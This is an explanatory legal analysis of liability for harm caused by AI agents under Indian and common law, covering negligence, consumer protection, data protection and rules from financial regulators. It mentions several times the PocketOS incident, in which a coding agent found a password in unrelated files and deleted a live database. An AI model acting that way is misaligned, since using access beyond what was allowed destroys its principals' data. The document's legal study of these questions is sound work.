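A company owes a duty of care to people it can foresee harming, if its relationship with them is close enough for the law to expect care. The clearest example involving AI is Canadian. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight to his grandmother's funeral. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot suggested he could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, and linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid the regular fare, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

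In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him untrue information through its chatbot, and that he lost money by relying on it.

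Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, considers that passage one of the two most important in the decision. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

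*Moffatt* has little formal authority, since a small claims tribunal's decisions don't bind even Canada's courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. But the reasoning doesn't depend on Canadian conditions, and an Indian court could easily apply it to a travel company whose agent gives customers wrong information.

Extending the duty to suppliers would be harder. Moffatt dealt directly with Air Canada, so the tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot's builder owed a duty too. An integrator that builds a booking agent knows that travellers will depend on it, so a court might well find that it owes them a duty. The model provider, however, sells to thousands of businesses and does not know who their customers are.

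#### Breach

A court has to examine whether the people who chose the agent, tested it, gave it access and supervised it were careful, because it cannot ask that of software. One wrong booking doesn't prove that any of them was careless. If the travel company's agent makes one error in 10,000 bookings and its human clerks used to make one in 1,000, using the agent may be the more careful choice. The company might still be careless if it skipped an easy precaution, such as showing the customer the date as "5 November" before paying for a non-refundable ticket.

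Negligence also depends on what the company knew. The first time an agent confuses the day and month may be bad luck, but after three complaints a reasonable company would fix the date format or stop automatic purchases. Regulators' rules can be evidence of what a reasonable company in a particular industry does, but a company that follows them may still be negligent.

Claimants often don't know what happened inside the company. Indian courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, if the defendant controlled the thing that caused it and such accidents don't ordinarily happen when people take care. A surgical instrument left inside a patient is a clear example. The inference is harder to draw when an agent's model, tools and servers belong to four firms, because each can argue that the others had control.

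#### Causation

The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the loss, usually by proving that the loss would not have happened without it. When several companies are involved, the carelessness of more than one may meet that test. In the Pune booking, a simple precaution by the travel company, the integrator or the search tool's maker would have prevented the error.

In *Khenyei v New India Assurance* (2015), a case about a collision between a bus and a truck, India's Supreme Court held that a person injured by the combined negligence of several parties may recover full compensation from any of them. A customer who proved that both the travel company and the integrator were negligent could therefore collect the whole ₹18,000 from the travel company, which would then have to seek a contribution from the integrator.

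Sethi and Barat warn of a "responsibility gap", in which no single company controls an agent enough to justify holding that company fully responsible. They add that an agent may recruit other AI systems as sub-agents, whose reliability nobody has checked. *Khenyei* narrows the gap, because a defendant can be liable for the whole loss without being its only cause. But an injured person still can't recover in negligence if each firm took reasonable care and the harm came from an unlucky combination of their products.

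Proof is the larger difficulty. The customer sees only a ticket with the wrong date. Different companies, some of them abroad, hold the logs of the agent's instructions, the request it sent and the search tool's reply, and running the agent again may not reproduce the error. India's evidence statute, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, helps somewhat by placing the burden of proving a fact on the party with special knowledge of it. A court could use this to make the travel company explain what its agent did. But the travel company and its supplier may not know why the model wrote "5/11".

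#### Foreseeability

A company is liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. Sethi and Barat consider this a particular problem for agents, because an agent chooses its own steps and may do things nobody expected. But common law courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events, which makes the problem smaller. For example, wrong bookings are an obvious risk of using a booking agent, even if the agent makes them in a strange way.

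The deletion of PocketOS's database is a better test. In early 2026, a company might have argued that nobody would expect a coding agent working on a test system to search unrelated files for a password and use it to delete live data. That argument would be much weaker after the incident's publicity in April. Each well-known failure makes similar failures more foreseeable, so the standard of care for companies using agents is likely to rise quickly.

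An AI agent's unpredictability can count against the company using it. A defendant might cite Godse's remark in Business Standard about risks nobody can yet anticipate to argue that an accident was unforeseeable. The claimant could reply that a company which knows its agent may behave unexpectedly has more reason to limit what the agent can reach. The reply seems stronger where a limit would have been easy to impose, such as a separate password for the test system.

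#### Damage

Agents mostly cause financial losses, which are harder to recover in negligence than losses from injury or property damage. Common law courts worry that one careless act could expose a company to claims from an unlimited number of people. Careless advice is an important exception, because the adviser can usually tell who will rely on it. *Moffatt* falls within this exception. A traveller who loses money because a model provider tested its model badly would have a much weaker case against the provider, which gave the traveller no advice. Negligence is therefore most useful against the company that dealt with the customer, but the customer may also have a contract claim against that company. Consumer law offers separate claims for defective products and poor service.

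Indian judges often consult English law on such questions. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, few cases on liability for AI harms have reached the courts there either, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, published a non-binding statement on the subject in July 2026.

### Can a company be liable for an agent as it is for an employee?

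*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. If a human clerk at the travel company carelessly books the wrong date, the company is liable for the clerk's negligence. A customer would prefer the same rule for an AI agent, because the court would then not need to examine how the company tested and supervised it.

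The doctrine fits AI agents badly because it transfers liability for a wrong that somebody else has committed, and software can't commit one because it owes no duties. Sethi and Barat suggest that the doctrine could still help by making the company responsible for actions, even unintended ones, within the role it assigned to the system. A court that accepted this would need some way to judge the agent's conduct. It could ask whether a human clerk would have been negligent in making the same booking, but there is no such comparison for tasks no human performs, such as adjusting thousands of advertising bids a second.

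There is a good argument for extending vicarious liability to AI agents. Otherwise, a company that replaces its clerks with an agent may reduce its liability to outsiders, who would have to prove that the company itself was careless. But the extension would also make companies liable for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Such a large change would be easier to justify if Parliament made it than if a judge did so in a single dispute. The *Moffatt* tribunal avoided the issue by treating the airline as directly responsible for its own website.

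Employers are still vicariously liable in the ordinary way for employees who work with AI agents. ANA Law Group notes in Chambers that an organisation may be responsible for employees who use AI systems within the scope of their employment. An accountant who approves an agent's payments without reading them may be negligent, and the employer would then be liable. Liability for deliberate wrongdoing is harder to establish. Poovayya & Co. describe an employee who tampers with a shopping agent so that it places and cancels orders and sends the refunds to the employee's bank account. The customers can identify a human wrongdoer, but to hold the employer liable they would have to show that the fraud was closely enough connected with the employee's job.

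The doctrine helps less when a supplier was careless, because a business is not usually liable for the negligence of an independent contractor it chose with care, and an integrator is normally an independent contractor. If only the integrator was careless, the customer's negligence claim would be against the integrator, although the travel company might still be liable for breaking its contract.

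### Strict and absolute liability

Under *strict liability*, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The classic source of the rule is the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. He had to pay even though he had not been careless, because a person who brings something dangerous onto land for an unusual purpose is liable if it escapes and does harm. The rule has exceptions, including natural disasters and the acts of strangers.

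India's Supreme Court went further in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987), after oleum gas leaked from a factory in Delhi. It held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity owes an "absolute and non-delegable" duty to ensure that nobody comes to harm, with none of the *Rylands* exceptions. It added that compensation should rise with the size and means of the enterprise. A later bench doubted whether this part of the judgment was binding, but in 1996 the court applied it to chemical factories that had polluted a village in Rajasthan.

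ANA Law Group, writing in Chambers, thinks courts may use similar reasoning where autonomous systems create "inherently dangerous risks". Sethi and Barat would reserve strict liability for systems whose risks are known and socially unacceptable. Neither test would cover a booking agent, because buying a ticket for the wrong month endangers nobody and lets nothing escape from anyone's land. An agent that deletes a company's records does serious damage, but it is still far less dangerous than a leak of poisonous gas. In Singapore, IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) explores how strict liability for agents might work, as one option for the future.

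But Indian courts have applied strict liability outside factories. In *M.P. Electricity Board v Shail Kumari* (2002), a cyclist died after touching a live wire that had fallen on a road. The electricity board blamed a person who had been stealing power from the line, but the Supreme Court held the board liable because it was supplying something dangerous and had to bear the risk. The same rule would probably apply to an agent that switched power lines on and off.

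In such cases, the company would be liable because of the activity, not because it used AI. If an agent opened the wrong valve at a chemical plant, the plant's operator would owe compensation for the leak, just as it would if a worker had opened the valve. Because the duty is non-delegable, the operator could not avoid liability by showing that an integrator had installed the agent or that a model provider had trained it badly.

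## What can a consumer harmed by an AI agent claim?

DSCI's guide aims to help enterprises, according to Rediff, but an agent's mistakes often harm ordinary customers. India's main statute protecting them is *The Consumer Protection Act, 2019*, which adds to their rights in contract and negligence without replacing those rights. It allows two main kinds of claim. A customer who paid for a service can complain of a *deficiency*, a shortcoming in how the company performed it. A customer harmed by a defective product can bring a *product liability action* against its manufacturer, its seller or a firm that services it. Product liability was new to the statute in 2019, and according to Conventus Law, those provisions took effect on 20 July 2020.

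The Pune travel company's customer, whose ticket was for the wrong date, probably can't claim under product liability. For product liability, the Act defines "harm" to include death, injury, illness and damage to property, but excludes "any commercial or economic loss". Distress counts only if it accompanies an injury, an illness or property damage. The customer has lost money, so the claim has to be for deficiency in service.

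Product liability would be available if the same agent made someone ill. Suppose a customer tells the agent about a nut allergy, and it orders an in-flight meal containing nuts. Any resulting illness is harm under the Act, but the customer would still have to show that a defective product caused it.

### Who counts as a consumer?

A consumer is someone who pays for goods or a service, or who uses them with the payer's approval. If a woman books a flight for her father through the agent, the father is a consumer too. But the Act does not cover free services. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper*, a study from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, that this may exclude incidents involving free AI applications. Even if the travel company charges nothing for using its agent, the customer pays for the ticket, so a consumer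 commission would probably treat the agent as part of a paid booking service. A company that earned only a sales commission from the airline would have a better argument that it served the customer for free.

The Act also excludes people who buy for resale or for a commercial purpose, which rules out most businesses that use agents. In *Poly Medicure Ltd. v. Brillio Technologies Pvt. Ltd* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a complaint from a medical device trader. According to Bar and Bench, Poly Medicure wanted its licence fee and development costs back for software that it said had malfunctioned. It argued that it was a consumer because it had bought the software for its own use, not to resell it. The court disagreed, and SCC Online's *Company purchasing automation software to maximise profits and reduce costs* explains that the judges considered the purchase commercial because a business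 automates partly to cut costs and increase profits.

The court applied the Consumer Protection Act 1986, but the 2019 Act has a similar exclusion, and its reasoning fits AI agents closely. The travel company therefore could not bring a consumer claim against its integrator, nor could an Indian company in PocketOS's position bring one against the maker of its coding agent.

The Act makes an exception for people who buy goods and use them solely to earn a living through self-employment. The exception refers only to goods, so a self-employed tailor who bought a laptop with a built-in agent could rely on it, but one who subscribed to an online agent might not.

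### The grounds for product liability

Under section 84 of the Act, a manufacturer is liable if its product has a manufacturing defect or a defective design, departs from the manufacturing specifications, fails to match an express warranty, or lacks adequate instructions or warnings. The customer doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, which Law.asia describes as no-fault liability. The term "manufacturer" also covers a firm that assembles parts made by others, such as an integrator that combines a model with a search tool. It includes a firm that puts its own mark on someone else's product, as the travel company would if it put its brand name on an agent it had bought.

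Section 86 sets a less strict standard for sellers that did not make the product. Such a seller is liable if it had substantial control over the design or testing, changed the product in a way that was a substantial factor in the harm, or gave a warranty of its own that the product failed to meet. It is also liable if it caused the harm by carelessly assembling, inspecting or maintaining the product, or by failing to pass on the manufacturer's warnings.

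A seller is also liable in the manufacturer's place if the customer can't identify the manufacturer, serve it with legal papers or enforce an order against it. An Indian retailer that sold a foreign company's shopping agent could therefore be liable for a defect in the agent, even one the retailer had no way to find.

Section 85 applies to a "product service provider", defined as someone who provides a service "in respect of" a product. A provider is liable for faulty service, harmful acts or omissions, inadequate warnings, and breaches of its contract or express warranty. A firm that maintains an agent would qualify if the agent is a product. The travel company fits the definition less clearly, because it uses the agent to sell tickets and does not service the agent.

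Section 87 contains the defences. A customer can't bring a product liability action against a seller if someone had misused, altered or modified the product by the time of the harm. The section does not specify who must have made the change, so a seller might try to rely on an update that the model provider installed.

Other defences protect manufacturers against claims that they failed to warn. A component maker is not liable for failing to warn if it gave the necessary warnings to the company that bought the component. A model provider could use this defence if its documentation told integrators that the model sometimes ignored dietary instructions. Manufacturers also don't have to warn about obvious or commonly known dangers. Publicity about agents' failures helps claimants in negligence, but it would help manufacturers here by making the dangers commonly known.

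### Is an AI agent a product?

A product liability action requires a product. The Act defines a product as an article, goods, a substance or raw material that "may be in gaseous, liquid, or solid state" and can be delivered. Software fits this definition poorly, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), nobody has yet interpreted the definition to include it. Mehrotra and Sharma (2025), in *Addressing Product and Service Liability Concerns in Artificial Intelligence*, find Indian law unclear on whether AI is a product or a service. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas lists the definitions of "product" and "defect" among the critical gaps in the current law.

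Kumar and colleagues are more optimistic and think the definition is probably wide enough to cover AI models and applications. But their quotation stops before the words about gases, liquids and solids, which are the main obstacle to that reading.

A consumer could answer that the Act elsewhere defines e-commerce to include the sale of "digital products", which suggests that Parliament did not think every product had to be physical. The consumer could also cite *Tata Consultancy Services v State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), in which the Supreme Court held that packaged software on discs was goods, although that case concerned sales tax. These arguments are strongest for an agent built into a phone or a car, because the customer can treat the whole device as the product, and weakest for an agent on a website, where the customer receives no copy of the software.

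### What counts as a defect?

Under the Act, a defect is a shortcoming measured against a standard set by law, by a contract or by the trader's own claims. An advertisement promising that an agent would "never book the wrong date" would therefore strengthen a customer's claim, and a notice that it "can make mistakes" would weaken it. If the supplier promised little, it is hard to say what error rate would make an agent defective. For example, an agent that orders the wrong meal once in 10,000 flights may make a passenger seriously ill even if it does everything its maker claimed.

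The concept of a manufacturing defect fits AI agents poorly. It normally describes one bad item among many good ones, such as a bottled drink with glass in it, whereas all of an agent's customers may be using the same model. An agent that ordered the wrong meal today may also order the right one tomorrow without any repair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* leaves open whether an agent's autonomous act can be a defect.

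The customer would do better to base the claim on a permanent feature of the design, such as the agent placing meal orders without showing the customer the ingredients, or without checking them against a stored list of allergies. That fault exists whatever the model writes, and a commission can assess it without understanding the model. However, the Act defines design by a product's "intended or known" characteristics, so a tendency that nobody intended or had noticed might not count until complaints revealed it.

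Kumar and colleagues also expect attention to shift towards design. They cite research showing that language models make false statements because of how they work, and suggest that authorities may have to examine the design of AI systems as well as their effects. Their example is a Californian jury's decision in March 2026 that Meta and Google were liable for building addictive platforms that harmed a young woman's mental health. ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $6 million and held Meta 70 per cent responsible and Google 30 per cent. But the case is of limited help in India, where, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, consumer law concentrates on how companies sell and whether they deliver what they promised.

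### Bringing and proving a claim

Consumers take their complaints to tribunals called consumer commissions, which operate at district, state and national level. Which level hears a case depends on the amount the customer paid, not the amount lost, so a claim about an airline ticket would normally start at a District Commission. The Act lets customers file where they live or work, usually within two years. Commissions are meant to decide a case within three months of the company receiving notice, or five months if the goods need testing. A company that loses must deposit half of the award before it can appeal. If an agent made the same error for hundreds of customers, those customers could ask permission to file a joint complaint.

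The testing procedure is written for physical objects. When a defect isn't visible, the commission seals a sample and sends it to a laboratory, which has 45 days to report. The commission can't seal a sample of an online agent, and the supplier may have replaced the model since the accident.

The commission decides complaints about services mainly on documents and sworn statements, and it can order the other side to produce records. The Act also lets it demand records from an "electronic service provider", a firm whose technology helps a seller reach consumers, which might include the maker of the flight search tool. Records showing that the customer typed "5 November", the agent sent "5/11" and the tool searched for 11 May would explain the booking, even if no one could say why the model used that format.

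Claims involving the model's behaviour are harder. Kumar and colleagues ask how anyone could prove that a chatbot's replies led a person to harm themselves or someone else, and expect the usual tests for defects and causation to work poorly. State and National Commissions can call on an expert if a case affects the wider interest of consumers, but the Act gives District Commissions no such power. Kumar and colleagues had seen no AI-related consumer cases in the courts, and suggest that weak technical capacity in enforcement agencies and low public awareness may explain this. Chambers also reports few AI-specific enforcement actions, particularly over agents.

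### The IIT Madras paper

Kumar and colleagues had no cases to study, so they compared the Act's definitions with examples. They matched a chatbot that encourages self-harm with personal injury, and one that misstates a refund policy with deficiency in service. They matched two examples of loss of control, a coding agent that wipes a database and a car that overrides its user, with deficiency, injury and property damage. They present these matches as illustrations and leave interpretation to the authorities and courts. The database example is the least convincing, because databases often belong to businesses, whose claims *Poly Medicure* would bar.

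Kumar and colleagues then compared the types of company in the Act with the developers, deployers and users in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. They suggest that data suppliers and model developers could be manufacturers. Firms that *fine-tune* a model, meaning train it further for a particular use, could be sellers and sometimes also service providers. Companies that only use such a model to serve customers would be service providers. So technically, the Act seems to cover everyone in the chain.

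They object that the Act assumes each company has a distinct role, while roles in AI overlap. They imagine a hospital whose diagnostic tool mistakes a cancer for a benign growth. The fault might lie with the company that developed the algorithm, the manufacturer that put it in a medical device, the hospital that relied on it, or the supplier of unrepresentative training images. Perhaps all four should pay something, but the Act gives no method for deciding how much each owes.

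The overlap alone is less of a problem than Kumar and colleagues suggest, because the Act expressly allows a manufacturer to be a seller too and includes service providers in its definition of a seller. The lack of a rule for dividing compensation is a more serious gap, although it matters more to the companies than to the patient. Kumar and colleagues propose looking at the American doctrine of chain-of-distribution liability, which makes every company that helped bring a product to the consumer liable. That would make it easier for the patient to find someone to sue, but it would not produce the proportionate shares they want.

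The guide recommends that the Central Consumer Protection Authority, the national consumer regulator, and two recently formed government committees on AI study the gaps and clarify how the Act overlaps with laws such as data protection. It proposes that India's AI Safety Institute train the consumer commissions and that the Authority inform the public. It also suggests revisiting the Authority's 2023 guidelines on *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate people's choices, because AI may create new ones.

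### Are "service" and "deficiency" broad enough?

Despite these worries, many consumers won't need product liability. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Act "seems adequate" for consumer-facing AI, and its rules on services are the main reason to agree. The Act covers "service of any description", including banking, transport and the supply of information. A service is deficient if it is faulty or inadequate in performing what a contract or a law requires. The Pune customer can prove that the ticket was for the wrong date without showing that software is a product or which supplier's part failed. The travel company then has to deal with the mismatch between developers and manufacturers.

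The remedies are narrower than the definition of deficiency. Under section 39, a commission can order a company to return what the customer paid, with interest, but the clause on compensation refers to loss caused by the company's "negligence". Read literally, the section would let the customer recover the price of the wrong ticket without proving negligence, but would require that proof for the ₹18,000 spent on a replacement. The customer could probably prove negligence here, because the company never asked for confirmation of the date. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution, an ordinary contract claim might be worth more than a consumer complaint.

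### Who would pay for the wrong ticket?

| Company | The customer's best claim | Its weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company | Deficiency: it sold a seat for the wrong date | Compensation beyond a refund may require negligence, and the terms may disclaim the agent's errors |
| Integrator | Deficiency: it did not make the parts agree on a date format | The travel company hired it, for a commercial purpose |
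| Maker of the search tool | Deficiency: the tool accepted an ambiguous date | It had no dealings with the customer, and the tool may have worked as documented |
| Model provider | Product liability: the model was defective | Lost money is not "harm", and the model may not be a "product" |
| Cloud provider | None apparent | Its computers did what they should have done |
| Airline | The no-refund rule is an unfair term | It supplied exactly the ticket that the agent requested |

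The claim against the travel company is by far the strongest. The customer could try to claim against the integrator by arguing that the Act protects anyone who benefits from a service with the approval of whoever hired it, and that the travel company approved its customers' use of the agent. A commission might answer that the integrator's service was commercial from the start, and that the customer bought a different service, the booking. This argument is even weaker against the maker of the search tool, which may have supplied its service to the integrator rather than the travel company.

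The travel company's most likely defence is a term disclaiming responsibility for its AI assistant's mistakes. Law.asia notes that customers can challenge such exclusions as unfair. The Act's definition of an unfair contract includes unreasonable conditions that put the consumer at a disadvantage, though it does not specifically list exclusion clauses. However, only the State and National Commissions can declare unfair terms void. State Commissions ordinarily sit in the state capital, so a customer in Pune who wanted to strike out the disclaimer might have to take an ₹18,000 dispute to Mumbai.

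## What duties do data protection law and regulators place on the company using the agent?

A disclaimer may reduce what the Pune travel company owes its customer, but it can't remove the company's duties to the state. Krishnamurthy (2026) explains in *India's AI Governance Regime* that India has no general AI statute, so those duties come from data protection law, the IT Act and the rules of individual regulators. Krishnamurthy describes this division of liability as "control-based". In practice, though, the law and the regulators mostly hold the company that chose to use the agent responsible, even when a supplier controls the part that failed.

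### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 covers digital data about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the *data fiduciary*, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A *data processor* handles the data on the fiduciary's behalf. The travel company decides that its agent will collect names, passport scans and meal requests to sell tickets, so it is the data fiduciary. The integrator that runs the agent and the cloud provider that stores the records are normally its processors. The agent is neither, because only a person can fill either role.

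Section 8 makes a data fiduciary responsible for what its processors do with the data, "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary". If the agent emails a customer's passport scan to the wrong hotel because the integrator mixed up two booking records, the company can't defend itself before the regulator with a contract that makes the integrator responsible for data security. The contract may let it recover money from the integrator later. The Act regulates processors mainly through the fiduciary, which must have a valid contract with them.

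A supplier can also become a fiduciary. If the model provider trains its own models on the travel company's conversations with customers, it is using the data for its own purpose and is probably responsible for that use. The travel company would still have to explain why it let the provider have the data. An employer also has to protect the customer records it chose to hold, even if an employee gives them to a browser agent the employer never authorised.

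Several of the Act's duties are harder to meet with an agent than with ordinary software. Consent covers only a stated purpose and the data necessary for it. An ordinary program reads the fields its programmer selected, whereas an agent trying to settle a complaint might search the customer's old emails and open a doctor's letter about an allergy. The company therefore has to restrict which records the agent can open, because telling it to respect privacy may not be enough. The company must also keep data accurate and complete if it is likely to use the data to make a decision that affects the person. A lender whose agent rejects an applicant because of an outdated salary figure could break that duty.

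The fiduciary must use reasonable safeguards against a data breach. The government's November 2025 rules under the Act list some of them, including access controls, logs, backups and security terms in contracts with processors. Companies must normally keep the logs for a year. A breach includes accidental destruction and loss of access as well as leaks, so an incident like the PocketOS deletion would count if it involved personal data in India. The company would have to tell every affected person and the new regulator, the Data Protection Board, without delay, and give the Board a fuller account within 72 hours.

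The maximum penalty is ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion) for failing to take reasonable safeguards, ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach, and ₹50 crore for most other violations. The Board can impose a penalty only if it finds the violation significant, and it must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether the company had done the same thing before, and what the company did to limit the harm. A leak doesn't automatically lead to a fine, because the duty is to take reasonable safeguards, not to prevent every breach. A company whose agent got around well-designed access controls would have a much better defence than one that gave the agent an administrator's password.

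The government can also designate a company as a "significant" data fiduciary based on factors such as the volume or sensitivity of its data. The company must then carry out a yearly assessment and audit, and check that its algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. These duties are more likely to affect a large bank than a travel company in Pune.

### Which duties are in force?

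Most of these duties are not yet in force. Under the timetable that the government published in November 2025, the Act starts in three stages:

| Start | What begins |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The definitions and the provisions setting up the Data Protection Board |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, firms that help people give and withdraw consent |
| May 2027 | The duties of data fiduciaries, people's rights over their data, and the penalties for breaking these rules |

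Only the first stage of the data protection framework took effect in November 2025, the date DSCI gives for the framework's "enforcement". The government amended the Act by an order on 5 October 2026, but DSCI says the order made textual and editorial changes and imposed no new obligations.

So in December 2026 the Board can't fine the travel company for the misdirected passport scan. But an agent that a company installs now may well still be running in May 2027, with access to the same customer records. A company that signs a three-year contract with an integrator today needs terms, such as access to logs and prompt notice of a breach, that will let it meet the later duties.

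### Why a penalty doesn't compensate the customer

Penalties under the Act go to the government. If the Board fined the travel company ₹1 crore over the passport scan, the customer would receive none of it, even if a fraudster had used the scan to take out a loan. The Act gives people the right to complain, but it doesn't let the Board award them compensation.

Section 43A of the IT Act, an older law, requires a company to compensate people for losses it causes by negligently failing to maintain reasonable security for sensitive personal data. Rules from 2011 define sensitive data to include passwords, bank and card details, health information and biometrics. A note about a customer's nut allergy would probably qualify as health information, but passport numbers are not on the list. Claims of up to ₹5 crore go to an adjudicating officer instead of a civil court.

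Section 43A can also apply directly to suppliers, because it covers any company that handles sensitive data on a computer system it owns, controls or operates. A customer could therefore use it against an integrator that carelessly exposed health data on its own servers, even without a contract between them.

Section 43A remains in force until May 2027, when the 2023 Act will remove it and the new duties will begin. Its removal should not cancel claims over earlier leaks, since repealing a law does not normally extinguish rights people have already acquired under it. For later leaks, customers will lose the only provision written specifically to compensate them for poor data security, while the possible penalties will rise sharply.

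Customers will still have other claims. The Consumer Protection Act treats disclosing personal information given in confidence as an unfair trade practice, unless the law allows the disclosure. A customer might also sue for breach of contract or negligence. A company could object that section 39 of the 2023 Act, already in force, bars civil courts from hearing matters the Board has power to decide. The better reading is that section 39 doesn't prevent a claim for compensation, because the Board can't award it. But until a court rules on this, a careful defendant will probably raise the objection.

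### The regulators' texts

Regulators have also issued texts on AI, some of which bind companies while others only advise them or are still drafts. On 5 December 2026, the most relevant ones had the following status:

| Regulator | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEBI (securities) | Amendments on AI tools, February 2025 | Binding |
| SEBI | Consultation paper on AI, June 2025 | Proposals only |
| Reserve Bank of India (RBI) | FREE-AI report, August 2025 | Advisory |
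| RBI | Guidance on model risk, draft June 2026 | Final guidance since 3 December 2026; binding directions override it |
| RBI | Cyber directions for non-bank payment operators, November 2026 | Binding, in phases |
| CERT-In (cyber security) | AI Security Auditing Guidelines, November 2026 | Advisory, though a separate binding rule requires incident reports |
| TRAI (telecoms) | Draft guidelines on responsible use of AI, 2026 | Draft |

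The SEBI, RBI and TRAI texts apply only to companies in the industries they regulate, so they don't cover the travel company unless it enters one of those industries. CERT-In's reporting rules apply to companies generally.

### SEBI's rule on AI tools

The clearest binding rule on who is responsible for AI comes from the securities regulator, SEBI, whose 2025 amendments apply to the firms it regulates, including stockbrokers, exchanges and depositories. According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), such a firm must take full responsibility for AI tools, whether it designed or acquired them. It is solely responsible for the privacy, security and integrity of investors' data, and responsible for all the consequences of AI outputs it relies on. AZB & Partners also read the rule as making the firm liable to investors for those consequences.

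Suppose a broker buys an agent to rebalance clients' portfolios, and a model update makes it sell the wrong shares. The broker can't refer the client or SEBI to the model provider. The rule applies however little a firm uses AI, so it would cover even a pilot with 20 clients.

SEBI holds the user responsible in the industry it regulates, which is hard to reconcile with DSCI's view that a choice between user and supplier is "legally flawed". A broker can still have a contract that requires the supplier to reimburse it, but DSCI's argument gives the broker no defence against the regulator.

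SEBI's June 2025 consultation paper proposes adding more specific precautions, including testing AI in an environment separate from the live one. The PocketOS agent reached the live system from a test environment, which shows why the separation has to be enforced by technical controls. In May 2026, SEBI's chairman said that guidelines on AI-driven trading would follow soon.

### The RBI's approach to models

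The RBI's FREE-AI report, published in August 2025, makes 26 recommendations on AI in finance and lists the difficulty of attributing liability as one of the risks. It proposes that banks remain liable to customers for any loss, but that supervisors be lenient about a first, isolated failure if the bank took precautions such as audits and incident reporting. A bank that ignored known problems or repeated them would lose that leniency. Under this proposal, a bank could escape punishment for an agent's unusual error but still have to compensate the customer.

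On 24 June 2026, the RBI published more detailed draft guidance on models, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). It defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that a lender uses to set interest rates, so an AI agent that approves loans or decides customers' complaints would easily qualify. The draft makes a bank accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, including third-party models.

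Under the draft, the bank should independently validate each third-party model before and after deployment, even if the supplier offers a certificate. A committee of the bank's board should oversee such models more closely, however low their risk. The bank's contracts should provide for technical documentation, audits by the bank and the RBI, and an orderly exit. If the supplier does not disclose enough about an AI model, the bank should identify and reduce the resulting risks, for example by limiting how it uses the model.

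That last provision matters because few banks can examine a leading model closely, and a small cooperative bank has little power to demand documents from a foreign model provider. The bank can still control what the agent does. It might let the agent prepare replies to borrowers but not change their repayment dates. The draft supports this approach by asking banks to consider a model's autonomy when they rate its risk.

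The draft also says a bank should assess the risk that a provider's update will change a model's behaviour after launch, and put stricter controls on automatic updates. If an update led the agent to move borrowers' payment dates and trigger late fees, the bank would be accountable for the outcome even though it had not changed anything itself. Customers should know that they are dealing with AI and be able to ask for a person.

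Under the draft, the bank is accountable for the outcomes of its models, and the board oversees the bank's system for managing them. Directors do not become personally liable for each loan that an agent wrongly refuses. ThePrint slightly overstated the board's role when it reported that the draft puts responsibility for AI decisions "squarely" with the board of directors.

The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that it keeps the draft's main positions on accountability, independent validation and human power to override or deactivate AI. The RBI may add further requirements for AI but has given no timetable. The draft uses "should" rather than "shall", and the RBI's binding directions prevail where the two conflict. A bank that departs from such guidance does not automatically break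 the law, but it would need to give its supervisors a good explanation.

By contrast, the RBI's cyber security directions of November 2026 are binding on non-bank payment operators. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) describes them as a consolidated rulebook written partly in response to weaknesses created by AI. According to DSCI, operators must report incidents to the RBI within six hours and undergo an annual system audit covering 20 areas. If an agent at such a firm exposed payment data, the firm would have to meet the six-hour deadline.

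### DSCI's response to the draft

In its formal response to the RBI's June draft, DSCI objected to undefined terms, overlapping governance structures, and the gaps on vendors, kill switches and incident reporting.

The objection about vendors is right that the burden is uneven. DSCI's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the draft "unsparing on third-party models", but it is the bank that must obtain documents and audit rights that only the vendor can give. If the vendor refuses, the bank must limit its use of the model under the draft, which imposes no consequence on the vendor. DSCI's one-sentence summary of its response doesn't make clear whether it wanted the RBI to place duties on vendors directly or to set clearer terms for their contracts with banks. Contract terms would be easier, since the guidance applies to banks and other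 financial firms, and most AI vendors are neither.

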